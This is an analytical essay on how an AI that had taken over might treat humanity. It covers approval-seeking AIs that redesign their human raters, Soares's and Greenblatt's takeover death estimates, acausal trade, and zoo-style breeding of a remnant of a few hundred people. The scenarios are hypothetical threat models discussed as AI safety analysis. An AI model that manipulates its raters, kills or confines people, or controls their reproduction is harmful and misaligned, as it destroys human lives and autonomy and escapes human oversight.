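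How an AI that valued human approval would treat people would depend heavily on whether it cared how it got that approval. An AI that didn't care, and wanted as much approval as possible, would first make its humans, or their replacements, as approving as it could, and then make as many of them as its resources allowed. That is breeding for traits followed by breeding for numbers, as with broiler chickens. If it instead wanted the highest possible *share* of people to approve, it wouldn't need large numbers and could prevent critics from having children.

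An AI might instead want people to approve of it because it had done well by them. Approval from people it had designed to approve would then be worthless to it, just as a cook learns nothing from diners paid to praise the food. It would have to leave people able to disapprove and then listen to them. In training, this aim could look identical to wanting approval however it was obtained, since the AI has not yet had a chance to redesign its human raters.

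An AI that valued variety would welcome unusual children whose births a eugenicist such as Laughlin would have prevented, but it could still treat people harshly. It might forbid marriage between peoples to keep them and their languages distinct, as Mussolini did for other reasons. Variety also doesn't require many people. By a standard measure of genetic diversity, fifty people picked at random from a large population carry about 99 per cent of it, though they would lack most of the rare variants and nearly all the languages and customs. An AI that only wanted its humans to do and say different things might keep Soares's puppets instead of people, since the puppets never repeat themselves either.

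### Freedom and people's own wishes

Suppose the AI values people for running their own lives. It could not then get more of what it values by controlling their births, because whether to have children, and with whom, is among the most important choices people make. If Hawkins had valued Rose Williams's freedom, he could not have served it by choosing Rufus for her.

This holds only if the AI values the choices themselves. Independence of mind is a personality trait, and an AI could breed for it as Belyaev bred for tameness, by letting only stubborn people have children. The result might be a population of very independent people, presumably the most likely to object to the programme, whose parents had no say in who could have children.

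An AI that wanted people to get what they wished for could go wrong in a similar way. An ordinary person might get six of their ten serious wishes, while a person engineered to want only a warm room could get everything they wished for. If the AI counted the share of wishes that came true, it would have a reason to replace ordinary people with engineered ones. If it counted the total, it would have a reason to make enormous numbers of people who are easy to please. To avoid both, the AI would have to care about the wishes people form without its interference, and it isn't obvious what that would mean once an AI influences nearly everything people see and do.

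Yudkowsky and Soares object to a "tightly controlled future" for related reasons, and think that holding civilisation to twenty-first-century values forever would be dystopian. On their view, an AI that respected people would have to let people's descendants become something it had not planned.

An AI that valued people's freedom would also have to accept however many children they chose to have. If women everywhere freely chose to have 1.2 children each, as in Singapore in 2011, each generation would be a little over half the size of the last, and eight billion people would become about 30 million in ten generations. An AI that cared only about not interfering would let this happen, but one that also wanted plenty of free people to exist could offer parents money, housing and help with child care. It would then be pronatalist but not a keeper, provided that people could refuse the offers,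 though a superintelligence might be so persuasive that hardly anyone did.

Parents' freedom can also conflict with their children's. Suppose a couple asks the AI for an embryo edited to be obedient, because they want a quiet family life. If the AI agrees, it helps produce someone less able to run their own life, but if it refuses, it decides what sort of child these parents may have. It could reasonably refuse, as many people would, because the child has to live with the result for longer than the parents do. But it would then be controlling a birth for the sake of a trait, in this case autonomy.

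## An AI that valued neither

An AI with no use for human workers and no fondness for human approval, docility or variety could kill people unintentionally while building something else. It could also leave them alone, or preserve them because it cared about them very slightly or because someone else offered it something in return. Only an AI that preserved people would have much reason to manage their births, and even that AI might not want any births.

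### Why indifference could be fatal

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. An AI with large ambitions would need energy and materials. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. It could also burn plants and animals for energy to get started quickly. And people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to get rid of people than to watch them forever.

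Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, replied in the comments that Soares should ask how much the AI would gain. He guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, since it would have to build more slowly to keep the Earth habitable, and Christiano put the delay at closer to a month than a year. Each year, the expansion of the universe carries about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies permanently out of reach, so a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in sixty billion.

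For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on preserving nature, or on respecting gods whose existence they doubt. Guarding against a rival would also take few resources. Another commenter pointed out that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with the human's own body.

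If sparing people takes so few resources, even a very weak preference for or against them would decide whether an AI spared them. Soares said he was writing about an AI with no such preference. Christiano thought that this kind of AI was possible but a less likely cause of death than war between AIs, violence by a weak AI during its takeover, or an AI that wanted something people got in the way of. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent.

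### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research broke the question into steps in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people now alive would die as a result, and that there is about a 25 per cent chance that everyone would. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

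His broad definition of death includes an AI changing someone into a very different person without their informed consent, so an AI that rewired everybody to approve of it would have killed everybody. It also includes scanning a person's brain and running the copy on a computer, unless the person would accept this on reflection.

Greenblatt begins with the AI's factories and power plants, which would make the Earth uninhabitable if nothing restrained their growth. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, but that motive might not be enough. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay, several AIs racing one another might be unable to, or an AI might never get round to such a minor goal. He puts the chance of such a failure at about 20 per cent, so the chance that the AI spares humans is 0.85 × 0.8, or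 roughly 70 per cent. He then lowers the risk slightly because there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI would care much more than slightly about keeping humans alive, and because some AIs might not want rapid growth at all. This leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
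| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth has not killed everyone | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, or about 25. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die. That adds 26 per cent of humanity on average and brings the total to about half. The takeover could kill almost nobody or almost everybody. A weak AI might have to kill many people to win, but it might spare people because it needed human allies for a while.

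The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent. One reader of the notes put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader thought that any concern for humans that survived in a misaligned AI would nearly always attach to something that took fewer resources, such as simulated people who say "amazing work" all day. Replacing 85 per cent with 12, and keeping Greenblatt's other guesses, lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70 per cent to about 10. Neither figure comes from measurement, and I know of no experiment that could settle the question.

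The researcher John Clark Levin accepts that people might survive but doubts that about half would. Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures include futures in which no AI takes over. If an AI does take over, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

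Levin compares this to air accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The analogy is weak, because no one in a crash decides who survives, while an AI that had already won could stop killing. Levin's better argument is that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight, and the AI would have to either destroy them or change its plans. Still, it might avoid that choice by moving people into shelters first, which Greenblatt thinks even a slight motive could lead it to do. Levin groups a remnant in a zoo with extinction, which makes sense in a forecast of deaths. But the difference is large for births, because an AI would be most likely to manage the births of a small remnant.

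### What slight caring might amount to

Christiano expects AIs to have some kindness mainly because humans do. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and he thinks they would devote well over a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures get what they want. Developers also train AIs on human writing and reward them for treating people well. Christiano therefore sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care a million times less than humans do.

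Yudkowsky and Soares reply, on If Anyone Builds It, that an AI would have to care in the right way, and that a small amount of caring doesn't make this easier. An AI that shared some human values might hold a few strongly and lack the rest, rather than hold all of them weakly. It might count every animal equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber other animals. It might digitise everyone's brain to save space and leave the copies in a simulated world, where the first to master the controls would rule the others until the stars went out. They also doubt that an AI would pick up stray preferences from its surroundings as people do, a habit they suspect humans owe to peer pressure and a tribal past.

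Christiano answers that anyone trying to help a creature that hated the help would normally try something else. If people told the AI that they didn't want to become digital copies, an AI that cared about their wishes would have a reason to listen. Soares worries that people might agree to every step and still reach an outcome that would have horrified them at the start. But the exchange made Soares somewhat more willing to believe that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

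Christiano seems more convincing about survival, since many different kinds of slight caring would be enough to stop an AI from killing people for a negligible gain. Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing about what would follow. Very few of those kinds of caring would give people a life they would choose, and many would lead to a life without children. Others hoped that a slightly kind AI would give people a pleasant future, which Soares described as small, limited and eventually childless.

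### People left alone

An AI might also let people live without looking after them. Greenblatt mentions AIs that dislike change or don't care about growth, but adds that if only one of several AIs wanted to expand quickly, it would do so unless the others stopped it. An AI that left people alone would probably still prevent them from building a rival. Soares considers it unlikely that humanity would end up like this, confined to the solar system and to simple technology.

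Such an AI could decide who had children but never would. Births would depend on what people wanted and on what the AI had left them. More children would die if it took the power stations and fertiliser plants, and women would probably have more pregnancies if it took the factories that make contraceptives. In both cases the AI would have changed the birth rate without any policy on births, much as Jamaican planters did while they could still buy replacements.

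### Keeping humans for somebody else

Greenblatt thinks the AI's small motive to keep humans could come from trade. It might keep some alive in case it met aliens who would pay for them as it spread through space. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings, perhaps to aliens who would put the restored humans in a zoo. A commenter asked why aliens would want a human zoo more than the AI did. The likeliest answer is that there may be many kinds of alien, and only one has to be interested.

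A stranger version is acausal trade, in which two parties who cannot communicate each work out what the other would do, and each keeps its side of the bargain they would have made. Christiano gives an example in which humans who kept control of their own AI simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that really had won could not be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation, and sparing people as a precaution would take few of its resources. Soares finds such arguments implausible. The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes gave trade with aliens a 5 to 10 per cent chance of saving anyone. The aliens would have to care about humans in particular, and not be just as satisfied with a trillion happy creatures of another kind. Greenblatt also raises a worse possibility, that somebody might offer the AI something in return for harming people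 as a threat.

The effect on births would depend on the buyer. If aliens paid by the head, the AI would breed for numbers, like a Virginia slaveholder who raised children for sale in Mississippi. If they wanted only gentle humans, it would breed for traits. If they just didn't want humanity to disappear, it would need to keep a modest population in good condition. An AI that had not yet met its buyer wouldn't know which to prepare for, so its safest course would be to keep a small, varied population and good records, and change as little as possible.

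### How zoos keep a population as it is

Zoos have long managed births for this purpose. By July 2025 more than 350 zoos and aquariums in the European Association of Zoos and Aquaria were jointly managing over 600 kinds of animal, according to van Oosterhout, Helsen and colleagues (2026), in *Genomics‐informed management of ex situ populations*. When the association set up its first programmes in the 1980s, it aimed to keep 90 per cent of the wild population's genetic diversity for 200 years. *Continued collaboration of ex situ and in situ programs is critical*, a paper on an endangered frog, gives 90 per cent over 100 years as the generally accepted standard.

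The basic tool is a studbook, which records every animal's parents. A coordinator uses it to calculate the kinship of any two animals, which is the chance that two copies of a gene, one drawn at random from each animal, come from the same ancestral copy. For full siblings with unrelated parents this is one in four, and for half-siblings one in eight. An animal's mean kinship is its average kinship with the whole population. The coordinator gives priority to the animals with the lowest mean kinship and pairs them with each other. If one founder has thirty living descendants and another has two, the second founder's descendants should breed next.

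EAZA's *Population Management* describes coordinators who recommend which animals to pair and which to move to another zoo. A programme's goal may be more animals, fewer, or the same number. If a captive population is declining and the species gains nothing from being in zoos, EAZA may recommend phasing the population out.

The coordinator favours genes because they are rare, not because they are good, so this is not eugenics. Under the same rule, an official in Virginia would have asked how many relatives Carrie Buck had, not how clever she was. But Buck would have had no more say in the decision, and a woman matched with a stranger by the studbook would be in much the same position as Rose Williams. By using donated sperm, an AI could at least avoid forcing her to have sex with him.

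Even preservation involves a little breeding for traits. Van Oosterhout and colleagues simulated captive populations under different rules for choosing parents. Pairing by mean kinship made extinction much less likely than random pairing did. Choosing the animals with the fewest active harmful mutations, while still balancing families, produced somewhat healthier animals than pairing by mean kinship, and much healthier ones if the founders came from separate populations. Captive animals can also adapt to captivity without anyone intending it. If people who coped badly with being kept had fewer children, an AI could end up with more docile humans without ever selecting for docility.

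### Contraception and surplus animals

Zoo animals now live so long that old ones take up the space that young ones need. Many zoos respond by giving animals hormonal contraceptives, castrating them, or keeping males and females apart. *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos* (Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 774 mammal populations in Europe and North America from 1970 to 2023. On average the populations grew steadily older. The share of females breeding was falling in 68 per cent of the surviving European populations and 49 per cent of the North American ones.

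Keeping zoo animals from breeding for years is dangerous because they may be unable to breed later. A zoo that allows exactly one birth for every death has no spare animals if a disease breaks out or several pairs are infertile. Meireles and colleagues recommend letting animals breed more freely and then moving the surplus elsewhere or killing it. Marcus Clauss, who led the team, told the news agency dpa that if he keeps every animal into old age, "I have no room for the next generation" (The Sunday Guardian's *Targeted killings needed to limit ageing zoo populations, study warns* (2026)). The public often disagrees. University of Zurich's *Rethinking Population Management in Zoos* describes the international row over Marius, a healthy young giraffe that a zoo killed because it had no place for him.

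An AI would have less excuse than a zoo. Clauss said that he probably wouldn't need to kill animals if he could keep building enclosures, and an AI with factories across the solar system could house a few hundred extra people with a tiny fraction of its resources. It might still prefer contraception or killing if it cared only about the population and not the people in it.

### How many people an AI would need

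Geneticists have a simple formula for how fast a small population loses diversity. Here diversity means the chance that two copies of a gene, drawn at random from the population, are different. N people carry 2N copies of each gene. Any two copies in the next generation therefore have a 1 in 2N chance of coming from the same parental copy, and on average the population loses that fraction of its diversity. After t generations:

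diversity kept = (1 − 1/(2N))^t

N is the effective number of breeders, which is usually well below the number of people alive. Children and the old don't count, and N is lower still when a few families have many of the children. In the last column of the table, N is assumed to be a third of the population.

| Keep 90% of diversity for | Generations of 25 years | Effective breeders | People alive |
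|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 8 | 38 | about 115 |
| 1,000 years | 40 | 190 | about 570 |
| 10,000 years | 400 | 1,900 | about 5,700 |

The zoo standard of 200 years is easier to meet with humans than with most animals, because human generations are long. But the formula covers only the gradual loss of diversity, and one epidemic could wipe out a group of 115 people. Witzenberger and Hochkirch (2011) reviewed 188 publications on captive breeding and concluded that a population needs at least 15 founders and 100 animals to limit the loss. Even if all 100 were effective breeders, they would keep 90 per cent of their genetic diversity for only 21 generations, or about 525 human years.

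People have worked out similar schemes for themselves. *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (2018) simulates a 6,300-year voyage whose crew must follow breeding rules and stay within the ship's capacity. About half of the simulated voyages that started with 25 couples arrived with a genetically healthy crew. With 34 couples, 94 to 98 per cent did, and with 49 couples, or 98 people, all did. Keeping 90 per cent of the founders' diversity over 6,300 years is a different goal and would take about 1,200 effective breeders.

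The 570 people in the table would be fewer than one in ten million of those alive today. If they lived to eighty on average, they would need about seven births a year to keep their number steady, compared with roughly 130 million a year worldwide today. Unless the AI wanted a reserve, it would not want an eighth birth, whoever the parents were, and this sets preservation breeding apart from both slavery and eugenics.

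The AI would also have a reason to delay births. Diversity falls with each generation rather than each year, so if parents had their children at fifty on average, using frozen eggs, the AI would need only 95 effective breeders for 1,000 years instead of 190. It could also equalise family sizes. If every couple had exactly two children who grew up to have children, the effective number would be nearly twice the number of parents.

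All of this control makes up for having very few people. Eight billion people would lose almost no genetic diversity in a thousand years, however they chose their partners, and even ten thousand could probably be left to make their own decisions about partners and children. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity and didn't mind there being many people could do it without a studbook. It would need to manage births closely only if it had already let the population fall to a few hundred.

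### Sparing the living and continuing the species

An AI could want to spare the people now alive without wanting humanity to continue, or the reverse. Suppose it wanted only to avoid killing anyone. It could feed and nurse eight billion people for the rest of their lives and prevent every birth, because each child would be one more person to look after. Within about 120 years nobody would be left. Greenblatt counts a takeover as extinction if it causes everyone's death within 300 years, so this policy would probably qualify, even though the AI had killed no one in the ordinary sense. If the AI also stopped people from ageing, humanity would not be extinct by his definition, but no more children might ever be born.

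Christiano describes a more generous AI that cares a little about what existing people want. Many of them want children, so it would have an indirect reason to allow births. But if the population doubled every fifty years, eight billion people would become about eight quadrillion in a thousand years, and an AI willing to devote only a tiny fixed share of its resources to humans would have to set a limit long before then.

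An AI that wanted to continue the species would need births, but it would have no reason to save any particular person. It could let nearly everyone die and keep the 570.

| What the AI wants to preserve | How many people it spares | Births it wants |
|---|---|---|
| The people now alive | All of them | None |
| What those people wish for | All of them | As many as they choose, up to a limit |
| A living human population | A few hundred or more | Enough to replace deaths |
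| Information about humans | Possibly none | None, unless it decides to restore them |

Fifty complete human genomes would fit on an ordinary laptop and, by the measure used above, would hold nearly all of humanity's genetic diversity. Zoos already keep frozen cells and sperm as well as live animals. Van Oosterhout and colleagues mention that scientists have cloned two endangered animals, Przewalski's horse and the black-footed ferret, from preserved material. In their simulations, the genetic damage from captivity hardly showed for about three generations, so they advise zoos to collect samples early. An AI following this advice would take its samples soon after the takeover and might then see less need for the donors.

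Restoring people from storage would be much harder than storing them. *HERITAGE* (2017), another study of interstellar travel, considers sending frozen embryos for robots to raise on arrival, but suggests that a ship full of living people may be better, because scientists can model how a population changes but not technology that doesn't exist. A cautious AI might keep a living population for the same reason, at least until it had successfully raised some children by machine. A genome also contains no language, memories or customs. Brain scans, which the AI in *AI 2027* stores, would preserve more of these, and Greenblatt thinks that running people as digital copies might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI satisfied with either kind of record could delay the next human birth indefinitely.
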